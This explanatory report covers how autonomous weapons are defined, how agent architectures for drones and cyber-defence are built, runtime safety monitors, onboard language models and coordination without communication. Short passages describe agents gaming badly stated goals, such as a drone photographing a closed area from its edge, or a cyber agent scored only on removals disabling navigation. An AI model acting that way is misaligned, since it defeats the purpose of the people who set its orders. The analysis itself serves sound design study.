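Suppose an armed drone loses its operator link and then does one of four things: (1) flies home; (2) follows a stored route and takes photographs; (3) finishes an attack on a target that a person has already chosen; or (4) searches an area, picks a target and attacks it. The verdicts below come from applying the wording of definitions that were not written with this drone in mind.

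| Test of autonomy | Flies home | Follows a stored route | Finishes an attack on a chosen target | Searches and chooses a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-level scale, 1978 | High for flying | High for flying | High for flying and guidance, low for choosing the target | High for every task |
| Air Force Research Laboratory, 2013 | No | No | Only if it handles something unforeseen | Only if it handles something unforeseen |
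| Defense Science Board, 2016 | No | No | Only if it composes its own plan | Only if it composes its own plan |
| "What, not how", 2019 | No | No | Only if it chooses its method | Only if it chooses its method |
| Three flexibilities, 2019 | Perhaps peer flexibility | Perhaps peer flexibility | Perhaps peer flexibility | Perhaps peer flexibility, and others if it can change its task or method |
| US directive, 2023 | No attack to classify | No attack to classify | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
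| Red Cross | No | No | No, if a person chose that exact target | Yes |
| Britain, 2017 | No | No | No | Only if it understands intent |
| China, 2018 | No | No | No | Only if it has all five features |

The entries for peer flexibility are based on how Auto-GCAS was treated. A remotely piloted drone that takes control when its link fails, and gives it back when the link returns, changes its relationship with the pilot much as Auto-GCAS does. But Zacharias and colleagues also expected a machine to take part in negotiating its new role, and a drone cannot negotiate with its pilot without a link.

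The definitions differ most on the last version. Suppose the drone flies a fixed search pattern and dives on any signal that matches a stored description, as the Harpy does. It would count as autonomous under the US directive and the Red Cross's definition, but as automated under the Air Force Research Laboratory's test, because its designers programmed the whole sequence. A commander who hears that this drone is "not autonomous" could wrongly conclude that a person will choose the target.

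Conversely, an unarmed scout that invents a new plan after losing contact could easily pass the board's 2016 test, but the US directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. The US and Red Cross tests are much more useful than the board's for determining who decides on an attack, but they don't help determine whether the scout will cope alone.

The third version is less clear than it looks in the table. If the drone loses its link seconds before impact, the person's choice of target still largely determines what it hits. If it flies on for half an hour toward a truck, that truck may have left and a similar one may have arrived. The drone would still count as semi-autonomous under the directive because its makers intended it to attack only the chosen truck. The directive sets no time limit on the operator's selection.

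### Do the US definitions need changing?

People had misread the directive long before the current argument. A former official whose office rewrote it recalls in War on the Rocks that campaigners thought the Pentagon was secretly stockpiling killer robots, while many people there thought autonomous weapons were forbidden. Before the revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* argued against a broad rewrite but criticized officials for introducing new terms, such as "AI-enabled autonomous systems", without defining them.

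The 2023 revision kept the basic categories. It replaced "human operator" with "operator", although its glossary defines an operator as a person. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) welcomed some additions but objected that key terms were still ambiguous and that some changes had made the definitions worse.

The argument became more urgent in 2026. Anthropic, an AI company, fell out publicly with the Pentagon, partly because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" while the Pentagon used the directive's wider term, "autonomous weapon systems". *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June, describes new guidance on choosing targets that the Pentagon approved in April. The guidance foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it, and suggests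 that US forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems", a phrase the directive does not define.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This is hard to reconcile with the directive's broad definition. Patriot missiles and the Phalanx, a rapid-firing ship's gun, can detect and fire at incoming threats by themselves, and US forces have had both since the 1980s. The official's statement could be true if "AI" excludes the older software in those weapons, but Horowitz counts such software as an early form of AI.

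In early June President Trump ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. A presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the update should leave the existing definitions largely intact. The four drones give some support to that view. The US categories distinguish a machine that attacks a target chosen by a person from one that chooses its own, and nobody has to judge how intelligent either machine is. The undefined phrases and the risk that an operator's choice becomes outdated are narrower problems that an update could address.

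Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, another former Pentagon adviser, want people to stop treating autonomy as a yes-or-no property. Their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026), describes a spectrum based on how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. This revives the idea of a scale, but limits it to those two functions and accounts for how people choose to use the weapon. Horowitz helped write the current policy, so he has a stake in its basic approach.

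A spectrum describes weapons more accurately, but lawmakers still need a point where a rule begins to apply. After about ten years of work, negotiators in Geneva recently agreed on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, which is less than a definition. The US Senate's draft defence bill contains dozens of pages of rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. Horowitz and Kahn worry that misunderstandings about the technology are already affecting such decisions. They also want lawmakers to distinguish weapons from software that only recommends targets to commanders, because people decide whether to act on those recommendations before anyone launches a weapon.

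## What is inside an autonomous agent?

An agent is software that senses a situation, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out. Its architecture is how engineers divide this work into parts and how those parts exchange information. After a machine loses contact, each part can use only the information and computing power on board.

A simple case shows what the parts do. An unarmed drone has orders to photograph a square area, 2 km on each side, and come home. Its camera covers a strip 100 m wide, so it flies 20 strips back and forth, starting in the south-west and working north. At 20 metres per second, the 40 km of flying takes about 33 minutes. Ten minutes after the start, jamming cuts its link to the operator. Five minutes later, a medical helicopter begins using the north-east corner of the area, and the commander closes that corner, 500 m on each side, to drones. The commander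 cannot send this change to the drone, whose route will take it into the corner 25 minutes after the start.

### Fast reactions below slow planning

Early robots worked in a single cycle of sensing, planning and acting. Shakey, which researchers in California built in the late 1960s, used its sensors to build a model of the room, searched for a sequence of moves that would reach its goal, made a move and looked again. The weakness of this cycle is that the situation can change while the robot is planning, so the plan may be out of date by the time it is finished.

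In the 1980s some researchers built robots with sensors connected almost directly to motors. These "reactive" robots respond quickly because they keep little or no memory and do not plan. A reactive drone could dodge a tree but not remember which strips of ground it had already photographed.

Many later designs combine the two. In the second volume of *Autonomous Horizons*, Zacharias and colleagues describe hybrid robots that plan slowly over a long period while a separate, fast loop senses and acts. A common version has three layers. In the survey drone, the bottom layer would keep the aircraft level and away from obstacles, correcting its flight many times a second. The middle layer, often called a sequencer, would fly one strip after another and detect when a step failed. The top layer would work out the route and could take several seconds to do so.

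None of these layers needs the operator link, so the drone can continue its survey after minute 10. Layering also keeps the aircraft stable while the planner is computing, but it does not protect the drone from a bad plan, because the lower layers will follow a route into the closed corner as accurately as any other.

### Beliefs, intentions and models of human thinking

Belief-desire-intention agents are modeled on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. An agent's beliefs are the statements it treats as true, such as "the link is down" and "the north-east corner is open". Its desires are the goals it could pursue, such as photographing everything and keeping enough battery to return. Its intentions are the plans it has committed to, such as finishing strip 12.

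Committing to a plan saves computing time because the agent does not reconsider everything at each moment. The designer has to decide what should make the agent reconsider, so that it drops a plan when the reasons for it no longer hold but does not reconsider so often that it gets little done.

Cognitive architectures are more detailed computer models of thinking. In ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed, separate modules handle vision, movement, memory and the current goal. A central set of if-then rules, applied one at a time, responds to what the modules contain. Researchers have used ACT-R to build a software member of a drone crew.

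ACT-R also models forgetting. The basic strength of a memory is

B = ln(t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + …)

where each t is the time since the person last met or used the fact. Inside the logarithm, a single use 16 minutes ago counts a quarter as much as a single use one minute ago. A drone's stored map does not fade in this way. Unless the designers record the age of each entry and make the planner use it, an old entry counts as much as a fresh one.

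Soar, another long-running architecture, proposes actions and compares them. If its rules cannot settle the choice, it treats the choice as a smaller problem, perhaps simulating each option. It can then store the result as a new rule and choose immediately next time. A survey drone built on Soar might have no rule for choosing between surveying the next strip and flying home. It could simulate the battery use of both and save its choice as a rule, though a rule learned on a calm day might be wrong in a strong wind.

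Zacharias and colleagues consider such models of people the best starting point for designing autonomous machines. They argue that an accurate model of human performance can guide engineers who want a machine to perform as well as a person, and that people may find it easier to trust a machine that approaches problems as they do. The argument depends on the models' accuracy and fits some tasks better than others, since human traits such as forgetting and tiring are not useful in a drone.

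### The Air Force's framework, part by part

Their own example framework borrows from several of these traditions. In it, information flows from sensors and databases, through five stages of assessment and decision, to the parts that act on the world. They offer it as one possible arrangement and concede that real functions would be more closely interconnected.

**Databases** hold the agent's long-term knowledge and its working memory. They may be on board, in a remote data centre or on other vehicles. After minute 10, the survey drone can use only the data it has on board, including its map, its list of closed areas and the photographs it has taken.

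**Sensors** include instruments that observe the outside world, such as cameras, and those that monitor the machine itself, such as a battery gauge. This definition also includes incoming messages, so jamming deprives the drone of one input among many, but that input is the only one that carries the commander's decisions.

**Fusion** combines these inputs. The software needs an estimate of how well each sensor performs in current conditions so that it can, for example, give infrared more weight than an ordinary camera at night. If the jamming also affects satellite navigation, the drone should rely more on its camera and motion sensors.

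**Perception and event detection** turns measurements into events, such as "link lost" or "aircraft nearby". It can fail when something happens that the designers did not foresee. For example, software that recognises only ground vehicles and people may not report a helicopter.

**Situation assessment** works out what the events mean and what is likely to happen next. For example, a lost link combined with poor satellite signals suggests jamming. The authors warn that poor sensors or enemy deception can make the assessed situation differ greatly from the true one. They suggest that an agent could also reason backwards, by assuming an explanation, working out what evidence it would produce and looking for it. If the drone detects a helicopter, it could assume the corner has become a landing site, then point its camera there to check before flying in.

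**Reasoning and decision-making** chooses what to do. An agent can match the situation to a familiar pattern, as experienced people often do, or it can calculate the expected utility of each option:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × U(a, s)

Here p(s) is the probability of situation s, and U(a, s) is how good or bad the result of action a would be in that situation.

**Planning and replanning** turn the decision into a sequence of steps. A conditional plan has branches, such as "if the corner is closed, skip it". That branch is useless to a drone that cannot find out whether the corner is closed. A conformant plan works without such knowledge. If the goal is to get home without entering a closed area, a route that avoids the corner is safe either way, but the drone misses one-sixteenth of the photographs.

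**Execution management** sends commands and checks whether each step succeeds. It can also monitor how close the machine is to its design limits. If a headwind is draining the battery too quickly, execution management should trigger a new plan.

**Effectors** carry out the commands. They include motors, the camera mount and outgoing messages, which in this case do not get through.

Four more layers support this chain. A human interface lets people inspect each stage, including which events the agent detected and the confidence it assigns to its plan. The survey drone's operator cannot use this interface again until the link returns. A learning layer can adjust most of the other parts before or during a mission. A knowledge base keeps facts about a particular job separate from general reasoning software, so engineers can reuse the same planner for other jobs. The bottom layer consists of software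 tools and collections of data.

Zacharias and colleagues list several things their framework lacks, including any part that generates new goals or reprioritizes goals. The framework also does not explain how an agent would grasp the wider meaning of a situation the way people do. Both gaps matter most when nobody can send the agent new orders.

### An old map and a badly stated goal

The survey drone can fail even if every part works as designed. At minute 25, its information about closed areas is 15 minutes old. The map still shows the corner as open, so the planner does not avoid it, and the drone flies into the helicopter's airspace.

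One remedy is to give permissions an expiry time. Suppose the drone may enter the corner only if it has had contact with its operator in the previous ten minutes. The permission then lapses at minute 20, and the planner leaves the corner out. The drone returns with photographs of 15 of the area's 16 squares, each 500 m on a side.

The drawback of this remedy is that the drone would skip the corner unnecessarily on most flights, when the corner would have stayed open. If every permission expired after ten minutes, the drone would have to abandon the whole survey. Planners therefore need to judge which facts can change within minutes, such as the use of airspace, and which are stable, such as the location of hills.

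A badly stated goal can cause the same failure. Suppose the designers give the drone one point for each square that it photographs and take away ten points if it enters a closed one. The drone's software estimates a 5% chance that someone has closed the corner since the last message. The expected value of entering is

1 − (0.05 × 10) = 0.5

so the drone goes in. With a penalty of 100 points the result would be −4, and it would stay out. The designers may have chosen the penalty months earlier, with no thought of helicopters.

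They could instead forbid entry, whatever the points. But a drone that must photograph every square without entering a closed one might fly along the edge and tilt its camera inwards. That could be sensible if the only danger is a collision and the drone keeps far enough away. If the commander had closed the corner to protect the privacy of patients at a field hospital, the photographs would defeat the purpose of the order even though the drone had followed it. To avoid this, the drone would need to be given the reason for the restriction and have software that could use it.

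### NATO's agent for defending computers

A cut-off vehicle may also have to fight malicious software in its own computers. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019), working in a NATO research group, designed an agent for this job in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*. They assume that hostile software will get into military networks and that jamming or radio silence will often stop a vehicle from sending data to experts elsewhere. Any crew aboard is unlikely to have the skills or time to respond.

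The agent has five main functions:

- Sensing and identifying the state of the world. It compares current readings with stored patterns to find anything abnormal or risky.
- Planning and selecting actions. It draws possible responses from a repertoire, ranks them by factors such as cost, delay and risk, and removes steps that do not suit its goals or the situation.
- Collaboration and negotiation. It consults other agents, a command centre or a person when it cannot reach a good answer alone.
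- Executing actions. It carries out the plan and checks whether each step ran and whether it had the intended effect.
- Learning. It compares results with goals and updates its stored knowledge.

Both checks during execution are useful because an agent may delete a hostile file while a second copy continues the attack. Checking only that the deletion ran would not reveal that the attack was continuing.

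The first, second and fourth functions broadly match the Air Force's chain from sensors to effectors. The main difference is that Zacharias and colleagues count messages among the sensors and effectors, while Kott and colleagues make negotiation a separate function. Kott and colleagues expect the agent to act without negotiating when necessary, because messages may fail to get through or reveal the agent to the software it is hunting. They do not specify how agents would find each other, what protocol they would use to negotiate or how they would revise a shared plan while carrying it out.

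The agent needs a model of the vehicle's computers in both healthy and damaged states. It can build the model itself, but this takes more memory and computing power and may make the agent easier to detect. It can instead download the model, but then the model becomes outdated while the link is down, as the survey drone's information does.

The agent's goals need similar care. Within rules of engagement, the agent may delete or isolate software on its own computer, and the authors accept that this could disable the computer or destroy important data. They argue that commanders must weigh this risk against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. If the agent were scored only on the hostile software it removed, it could disable the vehicle's navigation system without lowering its score.

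Kott and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, no agent with all these abilities existed. In their introductory example, hostile software enters a parked vehicle through maintenance equipment and spreads from one system to another. Agents on the vehicle warn each other, block changes to the radio's settings and send alerts to a command centre. Because the agents can send these alerts, the example does not show how the design would work in the isolation that Kott and colleagues expect.

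### A monitor that can overrule the planner

Engineers often cannot prove that a complicated planner will always behave safely, especially if it learned from examples, but they can put a much simpler program between the planner and the controls. In a design called Simplex, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, a monitor checks the system's state and hands control to a simple, well-tested backup before the system becomes unsafe. Auto-GCAS on the F-16 works on a similar principle, but it takes over from a pilot instead of a planner.

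The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the survey drone's backup is to brake and hover. If the monitor needs t seconds to react, the drone flies at speed v and it slows at rate a, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 10 m during a half-second reaction time and another 50 m while braking at 4 metres per second squared. If it is heading straight for the boundary of the closed corner, the monitor must therefore take over while it is still 60 m away. A wider margin allows for wind and sensor errors but leaves more of the ground beside the corner unphotographed.

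This calculation helps only if the monitor's map includes the boundary. If the monitor uses the same outdated map as the planner, it will let the drone into the corner. A separate sensor that detects nearby aircraft would give the monitor another chance to prevent a collision. The backup action must also suit the danger, since hovering in front of an approaching helicopter is not safe.

Monitors are best at enforcing limits that engineers can measure, such as distance, speed, height and battery charge, and are far less suited to checking whether a survey still serves the commander's purpose.

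### Language models on small computers

Some researchers have put language models, and related models that also process images, into the upper layers of drones. Such a model could interpret an order given in ordinary words or recognise a situation for which nobody wrote a rule. These models need a lot of computing power. *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026), a survey published in April, found that most methods run them on a computer on the ground, and that responses were too slow for practical flight in the few attempts to run them on board.

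A drone that has lost its link cannot use a computer on the ground, and sending data can cause delays even when the link works. In the real flights described in *SatNav* (2026), the model responded in about a quarter of a second, but sending it the video usually added three to five seconds.

Moving the model on board replaces the link's delay with the time the onboard computer takes to run the model. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models* (Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in simulation. A simple controller flew the drone and updated its commands 30 to 50 times a second, while a model examined camera images and gave advice. The controller discarded answers in the wrong format. A formal monitor is meant to guarantee safety, but this check does not, because a correctly formatted answer can still be wrong.

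The researchers estimated the longest acceptable delay by dividing the distance the drone could stray by its speed. On their indoor course, the drone flew at 0.5 m/s and could stray 2.5 m, so the model could take up to five seconds. They then ran three models on a desktop computer and on a laptop with less graphics memory.

| Model size | Computer | Average delay | Answers in the right format | Missions completed |
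|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | Desktop | 0.7 s | 14.5% | 95% |
| 8 billion | Desktop | 3.3 s | 99.5% | 100% |
| 11 billion | Desktop | 3.3 s | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 billion | Laptop | 2.4 s | 16.5% | 80% |
| 8 billion | Laptop | 11.5 s | 99.2% | 40% |
| 11 billion | Laptop | 31.4 s | 100% | 31.2% |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The larger models gave usable answers on both computers, but on the laptop the answers came too late. The medium-sized model completed only 40% of its missions on the laptop, which does not support Sodre and colleagues' conclusion that a model of this size offers the best balance across different hardware. The smallest model did better there, although the controller discarded more than four-fifths of its answers. The simple controller was probably responsible for much of that success.

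Giving the model a smaller job may work better. In *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on a Jetson Orin NX, a computer that weighs about 180 g with its carrier board. The model estimates whether a type of object is likely to move and how much room the drone should leave around it. A conventional planner does the rest, including all the steering. Each answer takes about 0.8 seconds, and the drone stores it to reuse when it next detects the same type of object.

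The team tested landings in simulation, with 50 attempts for each condition. In an open field with moving people and a moving vehicle, the planner alone succeeded 34% of the time. Adding the language model cut this to 6%, because wrong or garbled answers disrupted the planner. When the model could first look up relevant safety information, and the software forced its answers into a fixed format, success rose to 96%.

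In a separate test among simulated pedestrians and vehicles, the full system reduced collisions from an average of 1.35 per run to 0.45, though the drone flew about a quarter further. The stored answers covered everything the drone met, so the model did no reasoning during those 20 flights. Cai and colleagues leave the harder test, with unfamiliar types of object, for later work, so these flights don't show how a survey drone would respond to its first helicopter.

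Other measured response times vary widely with the model and the task. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model coordinating robots from a Jetson AGX Orin, another small computer, took an average of 12.4 seconds to produce an answer. On the same type of computer, the model in *LiteVLA-H* (2026) produced a single steering action in about 0.05 seconds and a short description of the scene in about 0.15. These timings do not measure whether the actions were good. *VLA-AN* (2025) describes real flights in which an onboard Orin NX did all the computing, including for multi-step instructions such as to turn, find a yellow cabinet and then locate a clock icon.

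At 20 metres per second, the survey drone would fly 16 m if the model took 0.8 seconds to answer, 248 m if it took 12.4 seconds and 628 m if it took 31.4 seconds. The last distance would take the drone across the closed corner. A slow model could still plan a route before take-off or while the drone hovers, but it could not answer in time to stop the drone at a boundary. A faster model would still lack the commander's decision, because no message about it reached the drone.

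### Buying the software separately from the aircraft

The US Air Force is also separating the planner from the vehicle in buying its collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed aircraft designed to fly missions with crewed fighters. Taylor reported that the service is developing the aircraft separately from the software that directs the mission (2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). The government owns the specification that connects them, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). It defines what information and commands pass between the two, and companies can write competing software to fit it.

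This puts into practice what the Defense Science Board recommended in 2012. When one company controls both the aircraft and the connections to its software, the buyer has to return to that company for each change. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) presents A-GRA as a way to end this dependence. By February 2026 the Air Force had put RTX Collins software on a General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI software on an Anduril aircraft, according to Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026).

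The separation should make upgrades easier. Engineers can change how an aircraft plans its mission without rewriting the safety-critical software that keeps it flying, and they can reuse the new version on other aircraft. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a promotional web page, claims that software can move between aircraft "in hours rather than months". It also describes an Anduril aircraft switching from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own during a flight. The flight shows that the connection works, but the page gives no measurements to support the claim about hours.

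A planner and an aircraft can share a common connection and still be unsafe together. Aircraft turn, brake and sense differently, so a planner that works well on one may require more than another can do. Reusing the same planner across a whole fleet also means that a single badly stated goal can make every aircraft err in the same way.

The published flights are stronger evidence that the software is compatible with different aircraft than that it can work alone. In one test that Open Arsenal describes, a person on the ground sent commands to the Collins software on a General Atomics aircraft for more than four hours, which required a working link.

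## How can machines coordinate when they cannot talk to each other?

Machines that lose contact can still coordinate by following a shared plan made earlier, watching each other, or predicting what the others will do. Each of these methods can fail, but even a radio link that works most of the time cannot guarantee that two machines will act together.

### The coordinated-attack problem

The computer scientist Jim Gray showed this in 1978 with a story about two generals. In the version in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), the generals camp on two hills with an enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

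General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A will not attack. B sends a confirmation, which also arrives. A now knows that B has the plan, but B doesn't know that the confirmation arrived, so B will not attack. A could confirm the confirmation, but however many messages they exchange, whoever sent the last one won't know whether it arrived.

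Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough for the two generals to coordinate an attack. With no messages, they cannot coordinate. Suppose that k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other must attack even if that message is lost. Then k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

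The generals lack what logicians call common knowledge. If Eφ means "everyone knows φ", then φ is common knowledge when

Eφ, EEφ, EEEφ, …

are all true, without end. Everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each message adds at most one level to this series, whereas *Common knowledge revisited* points out that each member of the group would have to learn infinitely many new facts.

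The proof rules out a guarantee of success but allows a good chance of it. Suppose A sends three messengers, each with a 90% chance of getting through, and attacks whatever happens. B attacks if at least one arrives. A then attacks alone only if all three fail, a probability of 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Many commanders would accept that risk if they trusted the number. But *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that the probability of a message arriving is often hard to work out in the situations this problem represents. An enemy who jams one radio message will probably jam the next two, so multiplying the three risks would be wrong.

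### Why the perfect plan is too hard to compute

Designers could avoid these exchanges by working out before departure what each machine should do in every situation it might meet. Researchers call this task a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It is decentralised because each machine chooses its own actions, and partially observable because no machine sees everything. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the machines' actions.

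Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, an online reissue of a paper from 2000, define it with these parts:

- a set of possible states of the world, such as the positions of two scouts and of a missing hiker;
- a set of actions for each of the m agents;
- the probability P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aᵐ) that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take those actions;
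- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each combination of observations;
- a reward R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ), which the whole team shares;
- a number of time steps, T.

A policy specifies what one agent should do after every sequence of observations it could make. The designers want the set of policies, one for each agent, that gives the highest expected total reward over the T steps. This is difficult because the reward depends on what all the agents do, but each agent must choose its actions using only its own observations.

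The number of policies grows extremely fast with the number of decisions. If two agents each have two possible actions and two possible observations, and each makes three decisions, then each can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different histories. Each agent therefore has 2⁷ = 128 policies, and there are 16,384 pairs to compare. With ten decisions, each agent has 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits.

A single controller that receives everything both agents see can work backwards from the end of the mission and choose the best action for each history separately, even though it also has a vast number of possible policies. This method doesn't work for agents without a link, because B's best action depends on what A is doing, which depends on what A has seen, and B doesn't know what A has seen. Changing A's action after one history can change B's best action after many.

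Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. This means no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a polynomial (such as n² or n³) in the size of the problem, n. In the worst case the time probably grows doubly exponentially, as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. For a single agent with a partial view, exact methods can hold the growth to 2ⁿ. When n is 5, 2ⁿ is 32, while 2 to the power of 2ⁿ is about 4.3 billion.

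The proof turns a puzzle about tiling a floor into a mission for two agents. Each agent is given the position of one square on a huge grid and must choose a tile for it without knowing which square the other agent has. The team is certain to succeed only if both agents carry the same correct tiling of the whole grid. Agents that cannot talk may therefore have to settle every detail in advance.

These results describe the worst case. Many real missions are easier because the machines rarely affect each other, as when scouts search different valleys. Engineers can also accept a good plan rather than the best one.

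### Plans agreed before departure

Halpern and Moses show that when messages may fail, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. Machines can still have common knowledge of information they all received before setting out and, if they share a clock, of the time. At five o'clock, each machine knows that it is five o'clock and that the others know it too.

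Two scouts can swap areas at 10:20 without communicating if their plan schedules it. They can still do this after losing satellite navigation, which many machines also use to set their clocks, because an ordinary quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is wrong by less than a tenth of a second after an hour.

Rules that depend on what one machine senses are much less reliable. If the plan is to swap areas when A's battery runs low, A may move into the area B is still searching, because B cannot tell that A's battery is low. Even "swap if the link fails" can go wrong, because the link may fail in only one direction. If B stops hearing A while A still hears B, B swaps and A does not.

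A small example makes it possible to compare the methods. Two unarmed scouts, A and B, can each search one area, X or Y. Planners have scored how useful each search would be, taking account of distance and cameras:

| | Area X | Area Y |
|---|---|---|
| Scout A | 9 | 7 |
| Scout B | 8 | 3 |

If both scouts search the same area, the team gets only the higher score, because the second search finds nothing new. The best assignment sends A to Y and B to X, for a total of 7 + 8 = 15. Planners who know these values in advance can load that assignment before take-off, and the scouts can carry it out without exchanging messages. But the values may change during the flight, and B will still go to X even if fog settles over it.

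### Auctions between machines

If some messages get through, machines can divide up the work during the mission. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, introduced two auction methods that need no central auctioneer. In one, each machine takes a single task. The other, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, lets each machine take several. It works as follows:

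1. Each machine builds a list of tasks, one at a time. It adds the task that would increase its own score most, provided that its bid (the size of the increase) beats the highest bid it has heard of.
2. Each machine sends its neighbours a record of the highest bid for every task, who made it, and how recent the information is.
3. A machine that finds it has been outbid drops that task. It also drops every task it added later, because it calculated those bids on the assumption that it would do the earlier one.
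4. The machines repeat these steps until their records agree.

Because neighbours pass the records on, a machine does not need a direct link to every other machine. The method guarantees at least half of the best possible total value, as long as taking on one task never makes another more valuable.

In the two-scout example, A and B both bid for X first, A with 9 and B with 8. When they exchange records, A's higher bid wins X, and B takes Y for 3. The total is 12, 80% of the best possible score. The auction falls three points short because A takes the area where it scores highest, although B is far worse than A at searching Y.

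If no messages get through, B never learns of A's bid. Both scouts search X, nobody searches Y, and the total falls to 9.

Losing an occasional message does less harm than a lasting split, because the next message carries the same record. The auction takes longer, and a scout that has to choose before the auction ends may choose wrongly. If jamming divides ten machines into two lasting groups of five, each group holds its own auction, and both may send a machine to the same area.

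Software can also make better use of the links that still work. Stone's *Comms down?* describes a US military project in which software ranked messages by importance and, when a direct link failed, looked for a route through another aircraft.

### Planned meetings

Scouts can meet at a prearranged place and time, exchange their findings over short-range radio, and separate again. The short range makes the exchange harder to jam.

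At 20 metres per second, a scout would take 200 seconds to fly 2 km to a meeting and 2 km back, which is about a tenth of a 33-minute flight. Meeting every ten minutes would use about a third of the flight time, but each scout's information about the other would never be much more than ten minutes old.

Using the radio to change a planned meeting leads to the generals' problem again. If A proposes a new place over a bad link, A cannot tell whether B will go there, and if B replies, B cannot tell whether the reply arrived. A sensible rule is to change the next meeting only while the scouts are together. They also need a rule for how long to wait, since a missing scout may be late or may have crashed.

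### Reading a teammate's movements

A scout that can see its teammate can work out something about the teammate's plan. Suppose B at first considers it equally likely that A is going to X or to Y, and then sees A turn west, towards X. A scout bound for X would turn west nine times in ten. One bound for Y would do so two times in ten, perhaps to avoid a hill. The probability that A is going to X is now

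0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82

so B should probably leave X to A.

Designers can make scout A's destination easier for scout B to predict by having A turn early and clearly towards its area, even if a gentler curve would save fuel. Roboticists call such movement "legible". But A cannot tell whether B saw the turn, just as a general cannot tell whether a messenger arrived. The method also fails when the scouts are far apart, or in cloud or darkness if they rely on ordinary cameras.

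Groups that fly close together can use simpler rules, such as those for flocking. Each machine keeps a safe distance from its neighbours, matches their speed and direction, and stays near the group. It needs to know only where its neighbours are and how they are moving. Piekarski, Sadler and colleagues (2016), in *Research and Vision for Intelligent Systems for 2025 and Beyond*, considered flocking reasonably well understood but only a small part of the problem. Flocking keeps a group together but does not determine which machine should search Y.

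### Simulating an absent teammate

A scout that can neither hear nor see its teammate can use a model of that teammate to predict what it will do. The two can also follow a timed plan, but the plan is fixed, while a scout with a model can adjust when something changes. Because timed plans also work in silence, Piekarski and colleagues, writing about future Army systems, went too far in calling prediction of what allies and enemies will do the only way to cope when communications fail.

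In the example, B carries a copy of A's values and A's rule for choosing. A's value is higher for X (9) than for Y (7), so B's software predicts that A will search X and sends B to Y. The total is again 12, as in the auction, although the scouts have exchanged no messages.

The scouts could do even better if each stored both sets of values and the same program for finding the best total. Each could then work out the 15-point assignment by itself. This requires identical data and rules, including the rule for breaking ties. If A follows its own preference while B calculates the best total, both will search X.

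Two teammates that try to predict each other can also get stuck in an endless regress. A's choice may depend on what A expects B to do, which depends on what B expects A to do. The second volume of the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* includes a diagram of this regress. Designers can end it by fixing an order, so that A always chooses first and B adapts.

A more serious error is to be wrong about whether the teammate is still working. If B has received nothing from A for some time, its software may wrongly classify A as crashed. B then searches X, the more valuable area for a scout on its own, but A is already there, so Y goes unsearched and the total drops to 9. The opposite mistake loses more points. If A has crashed and B's software still classifies it as working, B searches Y for 3 points and X goes unsearched.

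| Situation | A searches | B searches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan, loaded before departure | Y | X | 15 |
| Auction with working links | X | Y | 12 |
| No messages and no model | X | X | 9 |
| B predicts A's choice correctly | X | Y | 12 |
| B wrongly treats A as lost | X | X | 9 |
| A is lost and B treats it as lost | – | X | 8 |
| A is lost but B treats it as working | – | Y | 3 |

B can weigh these two mistakes using p, the probability that A is still working. If B searches Y, the expected total is 12p + 3(1 − p). If B searches X, it is 9p + 8(1 − p). Searching Y is better only when p is above 5/8, or 62.5%, so even if B is 60% sure that A is working, it should search X as if A were lost.

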